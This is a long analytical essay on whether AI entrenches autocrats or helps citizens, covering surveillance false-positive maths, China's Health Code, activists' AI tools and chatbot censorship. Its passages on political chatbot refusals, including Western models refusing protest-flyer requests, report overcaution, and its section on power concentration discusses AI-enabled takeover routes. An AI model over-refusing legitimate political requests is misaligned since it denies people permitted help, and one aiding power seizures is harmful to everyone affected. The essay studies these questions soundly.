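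The link between war and voting rights also has more than one explanation. German women gained the vote in November 1918, just after military defeat had brought down the Kaiser. The vote might have been a reward for wartime service, or they might equally have gained it because the old rulers were no longer there to prevent it. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent, and the cases too few, for confident generalisations.

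Von Knebel also doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites gave people the vote. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and Libya's rebels needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi even though Libyans owned plenty of guns. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat to a ruler, since a general strike or a huge unarmed crowd can also bring down a government. Von Knebel cites research that Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to head off unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel's review also concentrates on transitions that rulers started or assisted, which leaves out many of the cases where fear of the public would have mattered most.

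If fear mattered more than he thinks, AI surveillance may threaten democratisation more than automation does. A government that could stop a revolt before it began would have less reason to make concessions, even if it still needed workers.

The Gulf monarchies may offer a preview of rulers who do not depend on their citizens' labour. Oil pays for much of what these states do, and their citizens receive public services but cannot vote the rulers out. Von Knebel thinks such autocracies might be the most stable of all, because they could keep some popular support. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that losing economic bargaining power is more dangerous for people who have yet to win free elections than for those who already have them.

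Von Knebel notes that autonomous weapons could spread to groups outside the state. This might worry rulers and make them more eager to appease the public, but it would also arm terrorists and criminals.

### A 23% chance of rule by a few

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by nonplus (2026) that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Power is far less concentrated today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

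The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, arrives this century and researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both will happen would estimate about an 11.5% chance of reaching this outcome by these routes.

Heads of government are involved in more than half of that risk. The two most likely scenarios are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI and that a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, because their governments could see them becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop them. In a post about their coup report, Davidson and colleagues at Forethought suggest that someone who wanted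 to rule the world might do best to seize power first in whichever country led in AI.

nonplus arrived at the figures by combining gut estimates with a simple model that itself runs on more detailed gut estimates, and says that the ranges are wide. A model like this can help an author to be consistent, but it cannot make the original guesses more accurate. It can even magnify their errors. Suppose that a route to power requires four separate things to happen. If each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has a 6% chance overall. If each has a 70% chance, the total is 24%. Two sensible people could easily disagree by that much about each step, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to show which of them is right.

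The figure is therefore best read as one person's considered opinion. It should not count as independent support for the coup report or von Knebel's paper, since Forethought published the report and von Knebel lists the Forethought Foundation as his affiliation. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because readers can judge the reasons for it themselves, such as the fact that governments have police, armies and legal powers that companies lack.

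The estimate also has little to do with most entrenched leaders. To overtake the democracies in AI, an autocracy would need a world-class AI industry, which Cameroon and Uganda do not have. If a small group elsewhere gained control of humanity's future, Biya and Museveni would probably lose power along with everyone else.

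## The view that AI exposes rulers to costly errors

A surveillance system that treats loyal citizens as enemies can turn some of them against the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a ruler can reduce this risk only by missing more of the people who do want to remove him. They call the choice between these errors the autocrat's *calibration dilemma*.

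Risk scoring creates this dilemma because somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the police treat a person or message as a risk. Some harmless people score high, perhaps because they often phone relatives abroad, and some plotters score low because they are careful. A low threshold therefore flags many innocent people (false positives), while a high one misses many real threats (false negatives).

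Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen a regime in the short run and that it is good at recognising people the police already suspect. They have doubts about using it to search a whole population for opponents nobody has identified yet.

### Ten threats in a million people

They imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99% accurate. Overall accuracy can mislead here, since a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of these people. If the system instead correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else, it will flag about ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

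The reason is the low base rate, the share of the population that has the trait the system is meant to detect. There is about one threat for every 100,000 harmless people. For even half the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag no more than one harmless person in 100,000.

SKYNET, an American programme that searched for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan, still faced this problem with error rates far below 1%. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) cites leaked documents that put its false positive rate between 0.008% and 0.18%. At those rates, it would wrongly flag between 4,400 and 99,000 people in a population of 55 million.

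A ruler can always flag fewer innocent people by raising the threshold. The better the software separates threats from everyone else, the fewer threats he then misses. The table compares two hypothetical systems searching the same million people. When each system's threshold is set so that it is equally accurate about threats and everyone else, the weaker system is right 90% of the time and the better one 99%. The calculation assumes that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

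| Innocent people flagged | Threats the weaker system catches | Threats the better system catches |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10,000 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The owner of the weaker system has to make a painful choice between false alarms and missed threats, while the owner of the better one can cut false alarms from 10,000 to 100 and miss only two of the ten threats. Real scores are unlikely to follow such neat curves, especially at the extremes, but better software clearly makes this trade-off less severe, which an example with a single fixed error rate doesn't show.

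### Checking the flags again

The police could also run a second check on everyone the system flags. If that check were also 99% accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, it would clear all but about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people and still flag nearly all the threats. About one in eleven of the remaining flags would be correct. A third such check would leave about one innocent person flagged.

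But the two programs would probably make some of the same mistakes. SKYNET gave its highest score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A reporter who interviews militants may travel and make calls much as a courier does, so a second program using the same records could easily make the same mistake. If the second check repeated half of the first one's mistakes, it would leave 5,000 innocent people under suspicion, instead of the 100 expected if the mistakes were unrelated.

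Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a similar problem within a single system. He imagines a system that tracks 1,000 warning signs, such as visits to particular places, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each sign by coincidence. If the matches are independent, the system will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. But in practice, a taxi driver who passes one suspicious address probably passes many. Such correlations don't change the average number of matches, but they give more people very high totals, so false alerts increase.

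Pollanen does not consider how many real threats such a system would catch. He also calls a system unreliable if it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person, but few secret police forces would care about meeting that standard.

A good second check needs new information. AI agents could reread 10,000 files cheaply, but finding out why someone took a call from abroad may require a visit. If each case took an officer two days, 10,000 cases would occupy about 90 officers for a year. At the same error rate across China's 1.4 billion people, these checks would occupy about 127,000 officers for a year.

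Even a government that can afford so many officers cannot be sure they will do the job properly. In Xinjiang, a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform sends officials the names of people to investigate. One official told Human Rights Watch (2020) that officials could never have finished if they had taken every check seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, once they got a yes, record that everything was fine.

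### The Health Code and the end of zero-covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the covid pandemic. A change of colour could stop someone from travelling or even leaving home.

Officials sometimes set the threshold for flagging people very low. In November 2021, Chengdu flagged people whose phones had been in the same 800-square-metre area as a confirmed case for at least ten minutes. Within a week, five cases had led the city to flag more than 82,000 people, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus in China*. Those flagged needed two covid tests before they could go out again. Three local public health experts objected that the rule did not match any official definition of a contact. The system also missed people. One resident in quarantine still had a green code when it should have been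 red. Caixin (2021) reported that health officials in Changsha were using a similar rule, based on phones connecting to the same base station.

Officials could also use the Health Code for political purposes. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in Zhengzhou because the banks had frozen their savings. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that two city officials had red codes given to 1,317 of these customers, most of whom were outside the province. This was deliberate abuse rather than a prediction error, and it worked at first. According to the China scholar Patricia Thornton, many depositors could not use public transport, and some who reached Zhengzhou by train could not leave the station.

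By the autumn of 2022, the more infectious Omicron variant was spreading despite the controls. The government announced a limited relaxation on 11 November, but local officials were reluctant to follow it. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) reports that the authorities had punished more than 4,000 officials over outbreaks by May 2022, and no top leader had openly said that the policy was changing.

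On 24 November, a fire killed at least ten people in an Urumqi apartment block that had been under lockdown for more than a hundred days, although its area was officially low-risk. Many people blamed the lockdown for the deaths. A student in Nanjing protested by holding up a blank sheet of paper, and crowds in other cities copied her in what became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December, Beijing abandoned most of its covid restrictions.

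Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash": a government tightens control until it provokes a backlash, then suddenly loosens it.

### A failure of AI or of lockdown policy?

The protests seem to have been mainly about the lockdowns. Thornton writes that up to 300 million people were under some form of lockdown before the Communist Party's congress in October 2022. Perfectly accurate Health Codes would not have freed people whose whole district was closed. Once Omicron had spread widely, finding every infected person would have put more people in quarantine.

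The technology was also fairly basic. In an essay on China's covid apps, Liu points out that they were not cutting-edge and depended on enormous numbers of workers. Chengdu's ten-minute rule hardly needed AI at all. Liu also describes local officials competing to invent the strictest measures because they feared for their careers. This is probably the most useful lesson for political surveillance, since a police chief who will lose his job over one missed plot, but not over a thousand wrongful arrests, is likely to set a very low threshold for treating someone as a suspect.

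False positives were at most a small part of why zero-covid ended. In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, which Anastasopoulos and Lian cite, Pei (2023) gives more weight to Omicron and the damage to the economy. Xi Jinping was signalling a gradual relaxation by 10 November, more than two weeks before the nationwide protests. Pei thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one, and Thornton also thinks they affected the timing but were not the main cause.

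Others disagree about why the change was so fast. Deng Yuwen, a former party newspaper editor, saw the protests as a major political reason for it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* instead argues that local governments misread Beijing's signals and reopened faster than it intended.

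The government also loosened only its health controls. It went on to detain some of the protesters and censor discussion of the protests. The case therefore does not show a regime relaxing its search for political opponents because it had flagged too many innocent people.

### The fear of being watched

Anastasopoulos and Lian think much of the power of AI surveillance comes from people's belief that it works. They compare it to the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century so that a single guard could watch any prisoner at any moment. Like the screens in *1984*, it was meant to make people behave as if someone were always watching. Citizens who think software monitors all their messages may likewise censor themselves even if it monitors very few.

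The government then gets more obedience than its technology could enforce, but that obedience may be fragile. Suppose people will join a protest only if they think their chance of arrest is below 5%. The real chance is 2%, but official boasts have convinced everyone that it is 20%, so nobody goes. If people learned the real figure, many might go at once, and the police would find it harder to arrest any one person in a large crowd. The ruler would have little warning, because people hide their real views in public (preference falsification).

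A visible failure could weaken people's belief in the technology. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the Henan red codes and Iran's street cameras, which did not stop women from defying the dress code. They also cite research on "algorithm aversion", which finds that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That research is weak evidence about fear, because people can distrust a police algorithm and still be afraid of what the police will do with its results.

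Henan also shows that a system can survive a scandal. In June 2022 the authorities punished the officials responsible, but *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reported that some depositors' codes turned red again within weeks. A red code could keep people off trains even if they didn't trust it.

Unlike a missed threat, wrongful punishment may either weaken or strengthen a ruler's control. Anastasopoulos said in an interview for Gultasli's *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos* that authoritarian rule depends on people believing they will be left alone if they comply. They have less reason to comply if the innocent keep getting into trouble. But Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies China's use of data for social control, told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, that apparent randomness is part of how state terror works, because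 people never know when they are safe.

When real threats are rare, false alarms waste a great deal of police time, but that alone does not make the system a poor deterrent. In the example of ten threats in a million people, almost all the flags are wrong. Obedience is still much safer than opposition, because a harmless citizen has a 1% chance of being flagged and a real opponent has a 99% chance.

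### What better AI could change

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot solve the calibration dilemma, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

Part of this view follows from mathematics. As long as some harmless people score higher than some real threats, every threshold for flagging people will produce errors. When threats are very rare, most alarms will be false even if the error rate is low. But mathematics does not determine how low the error rate can go, and better software and new kinds of information can reduce it.

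The police can also avoid much of this problem by searching a smaller group. Suppose they examine 1,000 associates of known dissidents, 100 of whom are politically active. A system that correctly classifies 99% of the activists and 99% of the others will flag 99 activists and only nine other people. In Henan, officials could target the banks' customers without having to predict who might be angry.

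A government could also use several thresholds. It could read the messages of everyone with a moderately high score, question a smaller number and arrest only those with the highest scores. Most of the innocent people it flagged would never find out, so they would have less reason to be angry.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's other reasons are about human behaviour. Officials feed the software false data, and citizens change their habits to avoid it, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. A system trained on last year's behaviour therefore becomes less accurate. But evasion also makes it harder for citizens to organise a protest, since they are without their phones, and it can attract attention. Human Rights Watch found that the Xinjiang authorities treated repeatedly switching off a phone as suspicious.

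Some future protesters have no plans for software to discover, which is a harder limit. Many of the people who held up blank paper in November 2022 probably did not know a week earlier that they would. Software might have identified them as unhappy, but it could not have found an intention they did not yet have.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on the ruler's priorities. In the original example, the system flags about 1,000 innocent people for every real threat it catches. Punishing everyone flagged makes sense to a ruler who thinks that missing one threat would be worse for him than harming 1,000 innocent people. A second independent check reduces the number of innocent people flagged per real threat to about ten.

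Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that a rational dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. They tested the idea against records of Stalin's three main waves of repression. On this view, Stalin did not need an accurate list of his opponents because he was willing to punish many other people as well. Better information might even lead such a ruler to harm fewer innocent people.

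In a more recent example, the platform in Xinjiang produced 24,412 names of suspicious people in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 people to internment camps and arrested another 706, according to Chinese documents that ICIJ published. Experts who examined the documents judged them authentic, though China's government calls them fabricated. Human Rights Watch studied a separate list of more than 2,000 detainees and concluded that the system had flagged the vast majority for lawful, nonviolent behaviour, including one woman who had received four calls from her sister abroad.

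Anastasopoulos and Lian would reply that such mistakes create new opponents. This defeats the purpose only if it happens often enough. If one in 500 of the 10,000 wrongly flagged people became a serious threat, the ruler would have created 20 new threats while catching ten. If one in 2,000 did, he would have created only five, fewer than he caught. Nobody has good figures for this, and a ruler can lower the number by locking people up, at least until he releases them.

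Other citizens may not object on behalf of people who are wrongly flagged. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) found that people were surprisingly willing to accept false positives in the screening of air and sea travellers. This suggests that people may tolerate errors they do not expect to harm them much, although being stopped on a journey is far less serious than being sent to a camp.

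The errors often fall mainly on one group. Pollanen gives the example of two neighbourhoods of equal size, where the more heavily watched one has four times the other's chance of a coincidental match on each warning sign. With the same threshold for both, it gets about 23 times as many false alerts. In Xinjiang, the burden fell on Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, who had little power to make the government stop. Zero-covid, by contrast, affected factory workers, students and the urban middle class across the country at the same time, which made their anger much harder to contain.

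## The view that AI helps citizens and supports democratisation

Opponents of an entrenched leader usually have far fewer staff than the leader does. A small anti-corruption group needs an accountant to read government contracts, a lawyer to file complaints, a translator to reach foreign reporters and a programmer to keep its website running, but can rarely afford even one of them. Optimists think AI can now do much of this work for a few dollars, which would make corruption and abuse harder to hide.

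In the Journal of Democracy's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues that AI helps citizens against authoritarian rule. He writes that work that used to take activists weeks or months and cost $10,000 or $100,000 can now be done in minutes or hours for $10 or $100. He expects AI to add more to dissidents' power than to dictators', because dictators already have investigators, publicists and bankers, while most dissidents have none.

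The censorship researcher Molly Roberts suggested to Truex that AI could do some of the work of China's civil society, which has largely collapsed under government pressure over the past 15 to 20 years. One person with a few software agents might search millions of official documents for evidence to use in court against a local government. Such a search used to require an organisation, which the police could infiltrate or close.

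Dissidents could gain proportionally more from AI than the state does and still be no safer. Suppose AI lets a group of five do the work of 50 and a security service of 10,000 do the work of 20,000. The service's advantage falls from 2,000:1 to 400:1, but it can also watch twice as many people. The group gets much better at tasks that depend on its own effort, such as documenting a rigged contract, but its members may be more likely to be arrested.

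### What activists have done with AI

Some uses are small and practical. After Venezuela's disputed election of July 2024, a group of Latin American media organisations created two AI newscasters so that the government could not punish the real reporters. In Belarus, activists created an AI candidate for the parliamentary elections of February 2024 to publicise the dangers that real opponents faced. Cevallos (2025), in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, describes both cases and says that the newscasters helped protect reporters. Neither project weakened the ruler's hold on power. Maduro stayed in office until US forces captured him in 2026, and Lukashenko still rules Belarus.

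Human rights groups also use AI to sort evidence. In Syria they have used it to search satellite images and social media posts for signs of war crimes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used AI to search more than 250,000 YouTube comments about the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar for hate speech. Such work can support a later prosecution, but only if a court gains custody of the suspects. Cevallos's list also includes the messaging app Signal, but the encryption that protects activists who use it does not depend on AI.

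The evidence from Kenya comes closer to linking AI tools with a political result. In 2024 protesters used AI tools to understand the government's Finance Bill and to look up corrupt politicians. President William Ruto withdrew the bill after crowds stormed parliament, though he remained president. Kenyans could also read about the new taxes in newspapers and on social media, so the protests might well have been as large without the AI tools.

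Activists have also used AI to write software. In January 2026 the Human Rights Foundation paired eight activists with programmers in Austin, Texas, and the teams built and launched prototypes in 28 hours, according to *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6*. One was Agora, a platform for Venezuelan activists designed to resist censorship. Its developers worked on it with the opposition politician Leopoldo López and say in Soapbox's *Building Zuka* that it is now in production. A second event, in May, included activists from places including Nicaragua, Hong Kong, Rwanda and Serbia.

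A working app built in one weekend supports Gladstein's point about cost, but it matters more whether Venezuelans organise through Agora and whether the police can trace those who do. Gladstein's organisation sponsors these events and trains activists to use agents, so he has an interest in their success.

His most ambitious example is a hypothetical pro-democracy group in Turkey with 20 employees, whose AI reads the group's messages, publications and transcripts of every staff meeting. The director could ask it for a donor report and have a draft within minutes. The system would save days of paperwork, but it would also put nearly everything the police might want to know about the group in one place.

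The foundation is trying to reduce that danger. Companies that run commercial chatbots can read what users type, and governments may be able to force them to hand it over. Activists who use the foundation's tool can choose a model that runs inside a sealed part of a cloud computer, where the operator cannot read their messages. This does not protect them from someone who breaks into their phones. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7* reports an AI-driven hacking campaign against Iranians who had documented the regime's killing of protesters.

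In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) introduce ten essays that researchers and activists wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They argue that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption, and give three examples of countries where leaders lost power. In Hungary, exposure of state corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped the opposition to win. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters organised with smartphones and social media. Feldstein and Joshi do not credit AI with any of these outcomes, but they name it as a big reason for the rise in digital repression, from an average score of 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025 on the index they use.

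The documented benefits are mostly cheaper work and some protection for the people doing it. It is still unknown whether these gains change who holds power. The Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), a report on a Harvard workshop, found that movements lacked AI tools for difficult tasks such as working out which people and institutions keep a ruler in office. It did not establish whether such tools would help them win. Activists also tend to get new technology late. Cevallos says they often wait a year or more for the money and training to respond when governments misuse it.

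### Finding corruption in public records

Journalists have a clearer use for AI, because corruption often leaves a paper trail too long for anyone to read. Reporters have used AI to search millions of records and pick out leads, according to Diaz-Struck of the investigative journalists' network GIJN.

The leads still need checking. CNTI's research review *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* points out that AI works from existing data and cannot verify facts that nobody has digitised. A cash bribe may appear in no database, so somebody has to persuade a frightened official to talk about it. A June 2026 CNTI summary adds that cost, missing skills and language barriers keep many newsrooms from using the tools at all. These obstacles are probably greatest in poor autocracies, where exposing wrongdoing might matter most.

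In 2016, Page recounts, activists in Brazil launched a program called Rosie, which searches the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious payments and publishes what it finds. Rosie depends on a parliament that releases its members' expenses and a public that can vote those members out, and Brazil already had both. In Cameroon, Biya's government could defeat a similar program by keeping its accounts secret. Even if the figures leaked, Cameroonians would have to get past the electoral commission and the army before they could act on them.

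### Helping democracies to listen

Optimists hope that AI will improve representation and expose wrongdoing in democracies. George and Klaus (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think it could improve citizen participation and the work of government, but they also see substantial threats.

A typical deliberation tool collects thousands of written comments, groups similar ones and shows where people who disagree on most things agree. Officials could never read that many comments themselves, so they used to hear mainly from people who came to meetings. In pieces listed in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier describe CrownShy, a Scottish company developing such a platform; Team Mirai, a Japanese party built around digital democracy; and the use of AI in writing a new constitution for the US Virgin Islands. They also complain that candidates in the 2026 US midterms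 were missing the chance to use AI to listen to voters.

Some political uses of AI have little to do with listening. An AI avatar, for example, lets a politician talk to more people without hearing from any of them. Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0*, an extract from Sanders and Schneier's ideas, mentions South Korean presidential candidates who used such avatars to address voters in 2022, and a Brazilian town councillor who passed an AI-written law in 2023.

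Researchers can measure what people learn from AI more easily than whether it makes governments more responsive. Page describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people investigated political questions. Those who used AI became more accurate and better at telling true claims from false ones, but they gained about as much as people do from an internet search. AI may add little for people who can already search freely, though it could help those who read poorly or speak a language with few good websites.

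Deliberation tools also depend on the government wanting to please its citizens. A party that needs votes has a reason to act on their comments. An entrenched leader might also find the comments useful, but for identifying grievances to buy off or people to watch.

### How China censors chatbots

Citizens gain less from a chatbot if their government decides what it may tell them. China's government does this mainly by making companies responsible. Its rules for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must screen their training data. Before releasing a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, they must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that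 238 services completed this registration in 2024. The internet regulator also audits how chatbots answer political questions.

The censorship happens in several places.

| Layer | How it works |
|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns little about events that censors have already removed from the Chinese internet |
| The model itself | Developers train it to refuse or deflect, and copies that people download keep this habit |
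| A single answer | The company's service blocks the answer or replaces it with an apology |
| A conversation | The service deletes the whole exchange |
| An account | The service may suspend users who keep asking blocked questions |

Pan encountered the fourth kind when DeepSeek deleted her questions about the Great Wall. DeepSeek also censors inside the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carries over to models trained on R1's answers. A filter on DeepSeek's website could not cause this.

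Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than a refusal, which at least shows users that something is missing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, although BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models. Pan and Xu think users who know little about politics and ask in good faith lose the most, since well-informed users often ask such questions only to test the system.

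These differences could come from the models' Chinese training text rather than the rules. Pan and Xu found two reasons to doubt that this fully explains them. Switching from Chinese to English changed each model's refusals much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one did, and the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was a version from before the rules took effect, but it also came out of a university, which may have made it less cautious. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

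In a later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the country involved. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people act together than on whether it criticised the government, and they were more reluctant to help organise even a peaceful pro-government rally. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media had the same priority, leaving much criticism alone but removing posts that could bring people together.

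This weakens the optimists' case, because opposition movements need help with organising most. A Chinese chatbot may discuss a complaint about a local official but decline to help 50 people take it to his office.

### Western models and state media

Western chatbots also refuse some political requests. Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, nine of them American, for political criticism of leaders in different countries. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the models refused, on average, 34% of requests for five countries that restrict speech and 14% for five freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests.

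The board ran its tests from Australia, where such flyers are legal, yet some models cited laws against insulting the king of Thailand. Five requests per leader is a small sample and newer models may behave differently, but two models never refused, so this caution is the developer's choice. Chinese and Western censorship also differ in their targets. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found that each provider's models mostly held back on subjects sensitive to its home audience.

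A government can influence a foreign chatbot without giving its maker any orders, because models learn from text on the internet and governments publish a great deal of it. Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues (2026) traced this process in six studies in *State media control influences large language models*.

They first searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text. About 3.1 million documents, or one in 61, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the wording. A developer who excluded only official sites would miss most of the matching documents.

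The group then tested how such text affects a model by taking Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese, and training it further on 6,400 scripted news articles. When they asked it about China in Chinese, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text also moved its answers in this direction, but less. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was not.

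Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a commercial chatbot, so Waight and colleagues compared each chatbot's answers in two languages. Human judges who did not know which answer was which rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answers as more favourable to China's government than its English ones 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they did so about half the time. Across 37 countries, chatbots' answers in a country's own language were also more favourable to its government where the press was less free. GPT-3.5 is now old, but the researchers have repeated the language comparisons on newer models with similar results.

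The evidence from commercial models is only a correlation, and people who write in Chinese may differ from those who write in English for reasons other than state control. The Llama experiment makes state control a plausible explanation, because the researchers controlled the training. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), an earlier paper by Roberts, found that a program trained on China's censored Baidu Baike judged a headline about democracy in Hong Kong to be negative, while one trained on Chinese Wikipedia judged it positive.

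State media should have the most influence on AI models where few people outside the country write in its language. Turkmenistan's government produces a large share of all the Turkmen text online. Biya's government produces very little of the text in French and English, the languages most educated Cameroonians read, because nearly all of it comes from other countries. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been mostly unintentional. Roberts told Truex that Russia is already putting websites online in the hope that AI developers will train on them.

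### Are chatbots too hard to censor?

Some optimists think censors will lose anyway. Truex mentions a Wall Street Journal opinion piece titled *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism*. Censoring a chatbot is harder than blocking a list of forbidden web pages, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might write. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* acknowledges this difficulty but finds that Chinese companies had narrowed their chatbots' political answers without making the chatbots much worse at other open-ended questions.

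Roberts replies that the number of companies matters more than the number of possible answers, because a few companies are easier to control than a scattered web. She is unsure how long this concentration will last, since competition could spread people across many more models.

Pan sees a weakness in the censors' position because Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain to remove some restrictions. Gladstein says that by May 2026 a chatbot could run entirely on an iPhone. No company can delete a conversation with such a chatbot or report it to the police. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick into answering.

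Retraining a model takes skill, however, and may not restore facts the model never learned. Most people will use the chatbot already on their phone. In earlier work on the Chinese internet, Roberts found that censorship can succeed by making information inconvenient to reach, because most users give up even when a determined few get through. Activists may be among those few, but a mass protest also needs many of the people who give up.

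Roberts's argument fits China better than it fits most other autocracies. Biya and Museveni have no control over OpenAI or Google. They can block a foreign chatbot, or cut off the internet as Museveni did, but they cannot easily change the chatbot's answers. For now, citizens of many poorer autocracies therefore get better political information from AI than people in China do. Their rulers may be tempted to switch them to Chinese models, which would come with China's restrictions, but the developers of those models would have no particular reason to shield Biya from criticism.

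### The same hopes for social media

People had similar hopes for social media. Pan recalls that enthusiasts called it a liberation technology, and the Arab Spring of 2011 seemed to prove them right. She says social media helped protesters coordinate but did not bring the democratisation many expected. Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021. Governments learned to watch social media and to flood it with their own posts. Roberts thinks the outcome depended on who was using social media better at the time, and expects the same of AI.

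Social media helped bring down leaders in Nepal and Bangladesh, so the hopes for it were not baseless. But it proved better at removing rulers than at building institutions to replace them. AI could help with some of that later work, such as drafting laws or training new officials, but it cannot make a victorious army give up power.

AI may also be worse than social media at starting a revolt. A crowded square or a post with a million likes can overcome preference falsification by showing a ruler's silent opponents that others agree with them. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so someone who learns from it that a minister stole the road budget still doesn't know whether her neighbours are angry enough to march. Activists still need a public channel to share what AI helps them find, and a government can block that channel or crowd it with its own posts. Pan expects attention to remain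 the limiting factor. A true exposé may be harder to notice if everyone, including the ruler's propagandists, can produce a polished one for ten dollars.

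## Does AI give rulers better information?

Suppose a government seizes land in a rural county and 1,000 people there are furious. Fear keeps 900 of them quiet. The other 100 complain, but county officials who want promotion record only 40 of the complaints. A model that read every record correctly would still find only 40 angry people.

If every county lost information at the same rate, the ruler could multiply recorded complaints by 25 to estimate how many people were angry. But in a harsher county, 2,000 furious people might produce only 20 recorded complaints, and the model would rank that county as calmer than a less harsh one with more recorded complaints.

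Citizens hide their views, officials edit what they pass on, an AI model learns from whatever is left, and someone chooses which results the ruler sees. AI can avoid some of these problems, but it can also make mistakes.

Analysts can correct for missing material if they know how much of it is missing, according to *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a statistics paper that uses Chinese social media as an example. But the share of posts that censors delete keeps changing. Officials send the platforms new instructions every day and become stricter during a change of leadership, and the platforms do not fully comply because they want traffic. If censors deleted 80% of critical posts and 100 survive, there were originally 500. If the deletion rate could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, the original number could be anywhere from 200 to 2,000.

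Unlike outside researchers, a government can order platforms to keep copies of what they delete, but it cannot recover posts that people decided not to write.

### What people stop writing

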